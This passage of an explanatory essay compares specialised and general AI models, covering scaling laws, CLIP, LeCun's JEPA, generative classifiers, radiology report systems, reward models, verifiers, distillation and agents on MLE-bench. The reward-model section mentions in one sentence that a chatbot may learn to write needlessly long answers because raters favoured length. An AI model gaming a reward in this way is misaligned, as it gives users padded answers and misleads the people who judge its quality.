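| 10 million | 2.5% | 5.1% |

In either case, adding the last nine million photographs lowers the error rate by less than three percentage points. The 2024 MIT study of vision systems used a much smaller exponent, 0.12, which is why high accuracy was so expensive in its estimates.

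Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu made the first large measurements of such curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained image classifiers on between 1 and 800 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the models did little better than guessing. With more pictures, the error fell with an exponent of 0.309. Speech recognition had almost the same exponent, 0.299, while translation had 0.128 and predicting the next word only 0.066. Better architectures lowered the curves but did not make them steeper.

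With these exponents, ten times as much data halves an image classifier's error but reduces a language model's loss by only about 14%. Error and loss are different measures, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone in 2017 who used the steepest curve to predict which models would become general would have wrongly picked image classifiers, because the slope describes only how fast a model improves at one task.

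Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, extended the measurements to models with up to two billion parameters and three billion training images. They fitted a similar law to computing power C:

error = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The extra constant d accounts for the answers that even an untrained model gets right by guessing. Data and model size also had to grow together. One of Zhai and colleagues' larger models could not get below 27% error with 30 million images but reached 19% with more. The smallest models gained nothing from extra images. The curve flattened at the top end, and they took this as a sign of a ceiling on ImageNet accuracy.

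Scaling exponents depend on what researchers hold fixed. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) fitted a law with separate terms for a model's shape and its data, and found a data exponent of about 0.65. By that estimate, halving the part of the error due to limited data requires only about three times as much data.

Recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on or watch, can also improve predictably as they are scaled up. In 2024 Meta researchers described one with 1.5 trillion parameters, whose quality followed a power law over a thousandfold range of training computation. It treats a person's past actions as a sequence and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token. It has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but is used to rank posts and videos, so size and predictable scaling aren't enough to make a model general.

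### How a classifier's knowledge transfers

A large classifier can still be useful for tasks it was not trained on. Most of an image classifier's layers convert a picture into an embedding, and the last layer converts the embedding into scores for the labels. An engineer can remove that last layer, keep the rest unchanged, and fit a logistic regression to the embeddings of pictures from a new task. This form of transfer works if the embedding contains the information the new task requires.

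Zhai and colleagues trained their biggest model on three billion images with noisy, largely automatic labels from about 30,000 classes. With one labelled example for each ImageNet category, the model classified 69.52% of new pictures correctly, and with ten it reached 84.86%. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, which has about 130 times as many pictures as the ten-example version, raised this only to 90.45%. Discriminative training on broad labels had therefore greatly reduced the number of labelled examples needed to learn the next visual task. That task was fairly familiar, though, because the 30,000 classes probably include most of the objects in ImageNet.

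Accuracy on the training labels and usefulness for new tasks can also move in opposite directions. When Zhai and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights in the last layer, the model became less accurate on its original labels but better at learning new ones from a few examples, a result they could not fully explain.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found a related pattern across thousands of image models. As accuracy on the training labels rose, accuracy on new tasks rose and then levelled off. On some tasks, the fitted curves predicted accuracy well below 100% even for a model that made no mistakes on its training labels. A likely reason is that training rewards a classifier only for information that helps separate its labels. For example, a model that learns to name dog breeds can ignore how many dogs are in the picture, and training it on more pictures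 labelled by breed won't teach it to count them.

Fraud-scoring models and tumour detectors may not become general as they grow, mainly because more examples with the same labels improve only what Chollet calls local generalisation. When discriminative models did gain breadth, developers had broadened the labels as well as enlarged the model.

### Labels that CLIP computes from words

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, removed the fixed list of labels. An ordinary classifier learns a set of weights for each label from examples of that label. CLIP has a second network that computes the weights from the label's name, so adding a category takes a phrase instead of a labelled dataset.

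CLIP learned this from about 400 million pictures with captions. In each training step, it encodes a batch of N pictures as embeddings u and their N captions as embeddings v. For picture i, the probability it assigns to caption j is

p(j | i) = exp(s·uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s·uᵢ·vₖ)

where s is a scaling factor that CLIP also learns. Training raises the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to pictures. The formula is the softmax of an ordinary classifier, but the classes are whichever captions happen to be in the batch.

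To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for each option. Suppose the products u·v are 0.28 for "a photo of a zebra", 0.26 for "a photo of a horse" and 0.23 for "a photo of an okapi". With s = 100, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and under 1%. CLIP doesn't need a labelled set of zebra pictures to do this, though its training data presumably included captions that mention zebras.

This way of learning seems to help with unusual pictures. Zhai and colleagues' model beat CLIP on ImageNet by 90.45% to 85.4%, but CLIP led by 72.3% to 70.5% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places. Zhai and colleagues suggest that CLIP did better there because it hadn't been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two models differ in training data as well as objective, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

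CLIP's breadth is limited by the information in its training captions. In OpenAI's tests, it recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a logistic regression on the raw pixels, and it was poor at counting objects. It also tends to neglect word order. During training, a model can usually pick the right caption for a picture of a dog chasing a man without learning who is chasing whom, because the batch is unlikely to also contain "a man chasing a dog". CLIP can also choose only among the options a user writes, however many there are.

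Next-token prediction requires much more of a model given the same text. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so choosing the right caption amounts to answering at most 15 yes-or-no questions. Choosing one of 30,000 image labels also amounts to about 15, and choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to about 16. But a language model has to predict every token in a caption, and a page of text contains hundreds of tokens. Predicting them may depend on grammar, arithmetic or a character's motive. This variety is why one objective can cover many tasks, as Radford and colleagues argued.

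The number of predictions can't be the whole explanation, since a model that generates video has to predict millions of pixels, and most of them have little to do with understanding the scene. Yann LeCun's objection to generative models starts from this point.

### LeCun's case against generating everything

LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, long the standard design for image recognition, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised $1.03 billion in its first three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a conference in July he called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the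 biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

LeCun argues that planning requires a "world model", an internal model of how the world changes, because an agent has to predict what each action would lead to before choosing one. Text describes the world incompletely, so he wants machines to learn mainly from observation, such as video. But he thinks it is a mistake to make them predict every pixel, because, as the survey *World Models* (2026) summarises his view, this wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant details. A driver, for example, needs to know that a lorry is about to pull out, but not how each leaf on a nearby tree will move.

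There is some evidence for both parts of the argument. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model produced plausible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests that it had no reliable map of the city. For the part about pixels, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites tests in which video models that learned to predict, rather than to reconstruct the picture, produced the features most relevant to action.

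The taxi result comes from one small model trained on one kind of text, so it is weak evidence about today's language models. Modelling the physical world is also different from being generally intelligent. In 蒋's article, Mitchell says it is unclear what a world model should contain, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

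LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For video, training works roughly like this:

1. Take a clip and hide part of it.
2. Use an encoder to convert the visible part into one embedding and the hidden part into another.
3. Use a second network, the predictor, to estimate the hidden part's embedding from the visible part's.
4. Adjust the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and the actual embedding.

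With these steps alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every clip the same embedding, without learning anything about the clips. This failure is called collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes it and the usual remedy, which is to add a term to the training objective that forces the embeddings to stay informative. One version of this term requires the numbers in the embedding to vary by a fixed amount across the training data and to be uncorrelated with one another.

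A JEPA learns to predict embeddings that it computes itself, whereas a plain classifier learns to predict labels that people supply. It also differs from a generative model because it never learns p(x) and can't produce a clip. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that a JEPA identifies which representations are consistent with the observed data, without constructing the missing observation. Engineers who want labels have to train a small classifier on top of it.

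A robot can also use a JEPA to plan. It encodes a current camera image and a picture of the goal, then uses the predictor to estimate the embedding that each of many possible sequences of movements would lead to. It starts on the sequence whose estimated result is closest to the goal, takes a new image and repeats the process.

To test this, Meta first trained the model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on only 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, the model could use a robot arm to grasp and move objects in places absent from its training data, if people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals. With a classifier added, it also recognised 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a test of hand movements such as pushing or lifting an object.

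Later work has improved the planning. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the encoder, the predictor and the choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long sequences of steps, so the system still failed at more than half of the long tasks. At imitating recorded behaviour, it was only competitive with established methods. All of these tasks were robot control, so the results support LeCun's claim about learning from the physical world better than his claim about general intelligence.

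### A direct comparison with next-token prediction

AMI's researchers have also tested LeCun's idea on text. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied whether a model trained only on text and one trained only on images come to organise the world in the same way. For each of 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts, they found the ten pictures that the image model places nearest to that picture and the ten texts that the text model places nearest to that text. Their agreement score is the average share of neighbours that match. Random embeddings would score about 0.01.

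Their theory says that agreement depends on which pairs of inputs a model learns to place together. Two people's descriptions of the same street share only the street. The first and second halves of one description also share the writer's style, which no picture of the street contains. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction amounts to the second kind of pairing, because its loss splits into the two parts of a JEPA:

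−h·w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h·wᵥ)

Here h is the embedding of the text so far, and w_y is the embedding of the true next token. The first term pulls these embeddings together, and the second, which sums over the whole vocabulary, prevents collapse. A language model therefore has the form of a JEPA that pairs each text with its continuation.

In the main experiment, a JEPA learned from different descriptions of the same web image. It scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction on the same texts took 900 million samples to reach 0.111. That is 42 times as many samples, or 14 times as many tokens. A JEPA with 109 million parameters eventually scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size, scored 0.154.

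The JEPA's advantage seems to come from its objective rather than from the extra information about which descriptions belonged to the same image. Balestriero and LeCun tested this on a smaller collection of captions by giving a model trained with next-token prediction pairs of captions for the same photograph. Its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the JEPA scored 0.062.

The comparison with Qwen is less clean. A captioning program built on a language model generated two of the three descriptions of each web image from the image itself. The small JEPA therefore learned from text written to describe pictures, whereas Qwen learned from ordinary text. A follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), partly addresses this by training a JEPA of the same size on Wikipedia, where it agreed with an image model better than language models with up to 284 billion parameters did. However, the training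 also used an automatic search for pairings that improve this agreement, so the JEPA did not learn from Wikipedia alone.

Even at 0.184, fewer than two of the ten neighbours match. More importantly, agreement with an image model does not show that a model can do many tasks. The text JEPA produces only embeddings, so it cannot write a program or summarise a contract as Qwen can. *Platonic Reasoning* answers questions about brain recordings or simulations by converting the embeddings into descriptions and giving them to an ordinary language model.

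### The record of generative models

Generative models have done much that LeCun's argument would not lead one to expect. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. General-purpose models have also learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It is hard to maintain that such systems cannot reason or plan, though one can still argue that they do so inefficiently, or that they will never fold laundry as well as a child.

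*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies to LeCun that language models already are world models, though restricted ones whose states are texts and whose steps are tokens. It cites studies that found representations of the world inside models trained only on sequences of tokens. Newer methods train models to predict several tokens ahead, or the next internal state, and so fall between ordinary language models and JEPAs. If this is right, developers can move towards LeCun's goal gradually, without abandoning generative models.

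This reply fits the evidence better than the idea of two separate routes, especially since LeCun's own paper describes next-token prediction as a kind of JEPA. But it doesn't show that language models are the best starting point for robots. The generative models have done best in mathematics and software, where text captures most of the problem and a computer can often check the answer, while JEPAs have done best in tasks where neither is true.

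### Shortcuts and unfamiliar data

LeCun objects that generative models learn too much irrelevant detail, but this can be an advantage in ordinary classification. A discriminative model that tells dogs from cats by their collars fails on a dog without one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested whether generative classifiers avoid such shortcuts.

Their text classifier was a small language model trained on comments that each started with a marker for the label, so it learned p(x|y), the probability of a comment given its label. To classify a new comment, it computed the comment's probability after the "toxic" marker and after the "not toxic" marker, then picked the label that made the comment more likely. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a picture and checked which label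 best helped the model remove it. They trained every model from scratch, so none had an advantage from earlier training on broader data.

The table compares this method with standard discriminative training. Accuracy on "shifted" data is measured on the group of examples where the model does worst, on images from a new source, or on both.

| Test | Standard, familiar data | Standard, shifted | Generative, familiar data | Generative, shifted |
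|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifted sets. On CelebA, however, a discriminative method that rebalances the training data nearly matched it, scoring 68.9%. The Camelyon result is the most interesting for hospitals because their classifiers often lose accuracy at a new site.

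The image models differ in size and design as well as in objective, although enlarging the discriminative ones didn't help on Waterbirds. To isolate the effect of the objective, Li and colleagues compared toxic-comment classifiers with the same architecture and number of parameters. Learning p(y|x) gave 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, and learning p(x|y) gave 61.4%. Learning p(x) alongside p(y|x) gave 35.4%, so modelling the text didn't help unless the classifier also used that modelling to choose the label.

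This robustness can come with lower accuracy and slower classification. On familiar comments, the generative model was 79.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% for the discriminative one, so a moderator who cared only about the total number of mistakes might well prefer the discriminative model. Running a diffusion model as a classifier is also impractically slow, because with 1,000 labels and 100 noisy copies of each picture, one decision would take 100,000 passes through the network.

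Generative classifiers don't always outperform discriminative ones on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues built artificial data with one reliable feature, one misleading shortcut and many columns of noise. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better than the generative method on both familiar and shifted data.

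The training objective can therefore change how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, even when its architecture and training examples stay the same. But it did not make the model broader, since the generative classifier of toxic comments still only classifies comments.

### Separating the objective from the data

Neither this experiment nor AMI's measured how many different tasks a model can do. Researchers would have to vary both the training objective and the breadth of the data to find out which affects that number more. They could train one set of models by next-token prediction and another as JEPAs, each on narrow data and on broad data, with equal size and computation. They would then adapt every model to 100 new tasks with the same small budget. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers of tasks passed.

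| What decides generality | Next-token, narrow data | Next-token, broad data | JEPA, narrow data | JEPA, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | 60 | 65 | 10 | 15 |
| Breadth of data | 10 | 60 | 12 | 65 |
| Both together | 10 | 65 | 10 | 15 |

The result in the first row would show that the training objective determines how general a model is, whichever of the two objectives did better. That result already looks unlikely. Meta's recommendation model predicts the next item in a sequence, as language models do, but it remains a recommendation model because its data contain only people's clicks and views. It is still unclear whether an objective other than next-token prediction would produce an equally general model from equally broad data, which is the difference between the second and third rows.

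The choice of tasks could easily decide the outcome. A JEPA can't write, so the researchers would have to attach the same kind of small text generator to every model and train it on the same examples. A test of essays and programs would favour next-token prediction, while one of robot tasks would favour the JEPA. The researchers would need to choose a mixture of both before anyone had seen the results.

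## How specialised and general models are being combined

Many products contain both kinds of model. In radiology, a specialised model may look for disease while a language model writes the report. Chatbot developers use classifiers to score their models' answers, and general models label data and write code for small classifiers. In such cases, it is often unclear which kind of model automated the work.

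### One model looks, another writes

*Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes a platform on which hospitals store and view scans, with AI modules for screening mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI. In each module, deep-learning models first detect, locate, outline or measure the findings. A second stage drafts the report, under rules that limit what it can decide.

| Type of scan | What produces the draft | What is left to the radiologist |
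|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray or brain MRI | Rules that fill in a fixed template | Checking the findings and the text |
| Mammogram classified as negative or benign | A vision-language model, if safety rules accept its description | Checking the findings and the text |
| Any other mammogram | A fixed text with no interpretation | The whole interpretation |

A doctor must review, edit and sign every report, and the language model writes only about the mammograms with the least to report. This limits the harm from invented findings, but it doesn't help if the image model misses a cancer. The radiologist would then receive a fluent draft describing a healthy breast and might trust it too much, as readers in the 2004 experiment seem to have trusted unmarked films.

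Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, measured what this division of labour does for accuracy. Most report generators learn to predict the next word of a radiologist's report. If the radiologist mentioned an enlarged heart before fluid in the lungs, training penalises a model that mentions the fluid first, even though both statements are correct. Their system, CheXTR, instead treats the findings as a set F with no order. For images I and a report R,

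p(R|I) = Σ p(R|F) p(F|I), summed over all possible sets F

CheXTR predicts a set of findings, each with a name, a location and attributes such as severity. A fixed template or a small language model then turns the set into sentences.

The table shows F1 scores for how well the reports matched radiologists' reports on 14 classes of finding. CheXTR's training data came from MIMIC-CXR, while OpenI is an external dataset.

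| System | Parameters | F1, MIMIC-CXR | F1, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXTR with a template | 110 million | 0.626 | 0.556 |
| CheXTR with a small language model | 2.0 billion | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| Same image encoder and language model, trained end to end | 2.0 billion | 0.540 | 0.528 |
| CheXOne, a specialised report generator | 3.8 billion | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5, a general model | 9.4 billion | 0.501 | 0.496 |

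The end-to-end system is the most informative comparison because it shares CheXTR's main parts. Identifying the findings separately from writing the report seems to help, though CheXTR was also trained on location information that the end-to-end system did not get. CheXTR's lead over CheXOne almost vanishes on the outside data, and CheXOne's full text was closer to the radiologists' reports on MIMIC-CXR. When Seibold and colleagues gave their small language model the correct findings, its score rose from 0.606 to 0.825, so most of the mistakes came from reading the image.

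CheXTR also depends on general models for its training labels. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the findings from the test reports, and a smaller language model, trained on the corrected results, did the same for the training reports. This produced more than 550,000 labelled findings on frontal X-rays without anyone annotating the images by hand.

Hospitals can buy systems with a similar structure. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from whichever AI models a radiology practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's usual template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). In other systems, a language model decides which specialised tools to call, much as Drexler's high-level services call on narrower ones. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system of this kind that can manage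 an analysis of brain tumours over time, although its language model can't process 3D scans.

A classifier can even choose which tool to use. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, turned each request into multiple-choice questions for a model that answers without writing text. It chose the right tool, or correctly declined, for 97.0% of 1,952 requests, compared with 95.2% for the best language model they ran locally. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the language models' calls contained invented content, but none of the classifier's did, because it could only pick from options in the request or the tool's specification.

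### The classifier that trains a chatbot

A model trained only to predict text can imitate bad answers as well as good ones. To steer it towards good ones, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. *Libra* (2025), a paper on reward models, classifies conventional ones as discriminative because they map a question and an answer to a single number.

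Training uses the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the function that turned scores into probabilities in the spam filter. Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 77%. If the person did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the scores in the other direction more than three times as hard.

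Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. A high score means people would probably prefer the answer to others like it, even if all of those answers are wrong. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the people who compared answers tended to favour long ones, the chatbot may learn to write needlessly long ones.

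A reward model is specialised in its task, but developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that produces a score. It can score an answer about tax law or poetry only because the underlying model was trained on text about both.

### Choosing among many attempts

A similar classifier, called a verifier, can help after training by choosing among several answers. Suppose a language model solves a type of problem 30% of the time. In 16 independent attempts, it has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one right answer, but somebody has to find it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random from those it accepts. The pick is right with probability

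(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27/0.34, or about 79%

That is a big improvement on 30%, but making 100 attempts instead of 16 would leave it at 79%, because the verifier would still accept wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the figure would be about 97%. Extra attempts can help more when the verifier ranks answers by score, as long as the highest scores go to right answers.

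Some verifiers score only the final answer, while others score every step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the first kind outcome reward models and the second process reward models. Checking the steps can expose a solution that reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel out. In some fields, ordinary software, such as a proof checker, can replace the learned verifier.

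### Judges that reason before they score

Since 2025 researchers have also built scoring models that write out their reasoning before they score. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that analyses two answers in text and then names the better one. When a problem has a correct answer, the model in *RM-R1* (2025) solves it before comparing the two answers. This should help with questions such as the price of 15 discounted pens, because a model that scores immediately can't calculate the price first. *Think-RM* (2025) trains a reasoning model of this kind in two stages, first on examples of long reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

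According to the survey, reward models that generate text also perform better than discriminative ones on unfamiliar data. But a judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so a correct verdict doesn't show that its reasoning was sound. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match those that people gave. A correct verdict with a match of 0.4 receives a reward of 0.4, and a wrong verdict receives none.

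*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compares models on the small decisions that agents make as they work. Jev, the model that picks from a list of options, had an accuracy of 0.763 and cost $0.13 per 1,000 decisions. A reasoning model was more accurate, at 0.884, but cost $9.84 per 1,000 decisions, about 73 times as much.

Quick judges also vary widely in quality. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers without generating text, and their accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judging pairs of answers, ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines both approaches in one model, which can score an answer immediately or reason about it first. A company could use the quick score for most answers and reasoning only for close calls.

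### Teaching a small classifier

General models can also help make specialised ones. The simplest way is distillation, in which a large model labels some examples and a small classifier is trained on those labels. Suppose a company wants to find the complaints among 10 million letters of 500 tokens each. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, classifying each letter with a one-word verdict of about ten tokens costs 0.44 cents, or $44,000 in total. Labelling 5,000 letters costs $22, and a small classifier trained on those can classify the rest for almost nothing.

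A small model trained on a large model's labels often loses little accuracy. *Poodle* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 film reviews, half of them used for training. The large model classified 93.7% of the test reviews correctly. A BERT classifier trained on its labels was competitive, even though it read at most 256 tokens of each review and the large model read up to 1,024.

A small classifier can become more accurate than the large model that generated its training data. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a large model wrote artificial examples of each category in many languages, and small models were trained on them. The small models soon classified real texts more accurately than the large one, although in widely spoken languages they sometimes needed 100 to 150 examples to do so reliably. One possible reason is that writing a text of a given category, such as a complaint,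 is easier for the large model than recognising one. In the notation used for the spam filter, the large model supplies samples from p(x|y), and the small one learns p(y|x).

Choosing the examples carefully reduces the cost further. In *LLM on a Budget*, a Federal Reserve paper, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) favoured texts the small model was uncertain about, and needed up to 80% fewer labels than with random selection. That would save less than $18 in the example of the letters, but it would matter much more if each document were a long contract or a person had to check every label.

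People still need to check some labels. If the large model mistakes sarcastic praise for real praise, the classifier will learn the same mistake, and a test against the large model's own labels won't reveal it. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for labelling emotions in Polish texts. A large model labelled each text three times, the most common label was chosen, and people checked the results before the small models were trained.

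### Agents that enter modelling competitions

Besides labelling data, somebody has to choose a model, write the training code and fix it when it fails. MLE-bench tests whether AI agents can do this work. OpenAI built the test from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate model for a given dataset (*MLEvolve*, 2026). An experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours each, but 15 would take more than ten hours each. In a typical Kaggle competition, entrants predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, including rules absent from the training data (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026).

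Agents earn medals by the standards Kaggle set for people. In a competition with 1,000 teams, gold requires a top-12 finish. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76%), including 19 golds. It had 48 hours for each competition, twice the test's usual limit. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes another agent that had medals in 35 competitions within four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs. Higher figures need checking. The 85.7% in *EurekAgent* (2026), for example, represents six medals in seven selected competitions.

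Medals are also a noisy measure. *MLE-World* (2026) compares two agents. The one that won gold more often (11.8% of the time, against 5.9%) submitted a valid solution less often (78.4%, against 96.1%) and had a lower average rank. A firm that needs a usable fraud model by a deadline would probably prefer the other agent. Successful solutions to many old competitions are also on the web, so the language models' training data may include them.

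Even so, agents can now do much of the work that took six IBM engineers six months in the MIT cost estimate. If two days of computing and model use cost $500, an invented but plausible figure, a firm could afford to try a classifier for tasks far too small to justify hiring a team. It would still have to pay for everything a competition provides in advance, including clean data, a fixed measure of success and a decision about what to predict. It would also have to connect the finished model to its other software.

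### Dividing the credit

Cheaper classifiers could make both routes to automation grow together. Better general models would lead firms to build more specialised ones, which would take over decisions too numerous for a general model to make cheaply. Most of the automation would then appear to come from specialised models if measured by number of decisions, even though general models had supplied the labels and code used to build them.

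In an invented example, an insurer could save $60,000 a year with a general model alone, $40,000 with a hand-built classifier alone, and $130,000 by using the general model to build and supervise a classifier. Removing the general model from the combination would lose $90,000, and removing the classifier would lose $70,000. These losses total $160,000, more than the combination saves, so they can't both be shares of the credit. Economists divide the credit in such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It gives $75,000 to the general model and $55,000 to the classifier. To apply it, the insurer would need to know what it would have saved with each part alone, which firms seldom have a reason to find out.

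### If general models absorb the parts

These combinations may not last, because general models could take over the specialised parts. This is already happening with some reward models, which now write out their judgements as a chatbot would. Neuro-VL, the brain-scan model from *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, interprets the images and writes the report, whereas Agent One uses separate stages for these two tasks.

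Jev and its competitors are a more direct threat to small text classifiers. *Jevidence* (2026) describes such models as classifiers built on top of language models. Because the user supplies the options, the same model can sort complaints or check contracts. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 datasets without training it on any of them, and paid $9.15. At that rate, sorting the 10 million letters would cost about $264. Distilling a classifier would save at most that much, which is less than a day's pay for an engineer.

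Jev's probabilities are also useful for deciding when to involve a person. On a test with 77 kinds of banking query, Jev classified 79.7% of all queries correctly, and 96.3% of the half about which it was most confident. A bank could answer that half automatically and send the rest to its staff. Deußer and colleagues also found that Jev's accuracy on a reading test was 97.2% in English but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. They suspect that Jev's training data included questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, because the model did better on the subjects that need calculation than on the others. If so, its high MMLU score overstates its ability.

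*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested how far this replacement could go by substituting Jev for the methods used in 24 research papers. Jev was good enough to replace the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included only four of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's own labelled data, but all eight of the others. Decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare gave mostly similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to Jev.

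The classifiers most at risk of being replaced are therefore those trained without their own labelled data, including many that firms distil from a general model. A general model already has the knowledge these classifiers need, which makes them cheap to build but also means a cheap general model can replace them. The replacement may still be discriminative, as Jev is.

A bank's fraud model is much harder for a general model to absorb, because it was trained on records that the general model has never had access to. Numerical measurements are another obstacle. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports that on one set of physiological data, Jev was right at most 27.6% of the time, while a program that always gave the most common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time.
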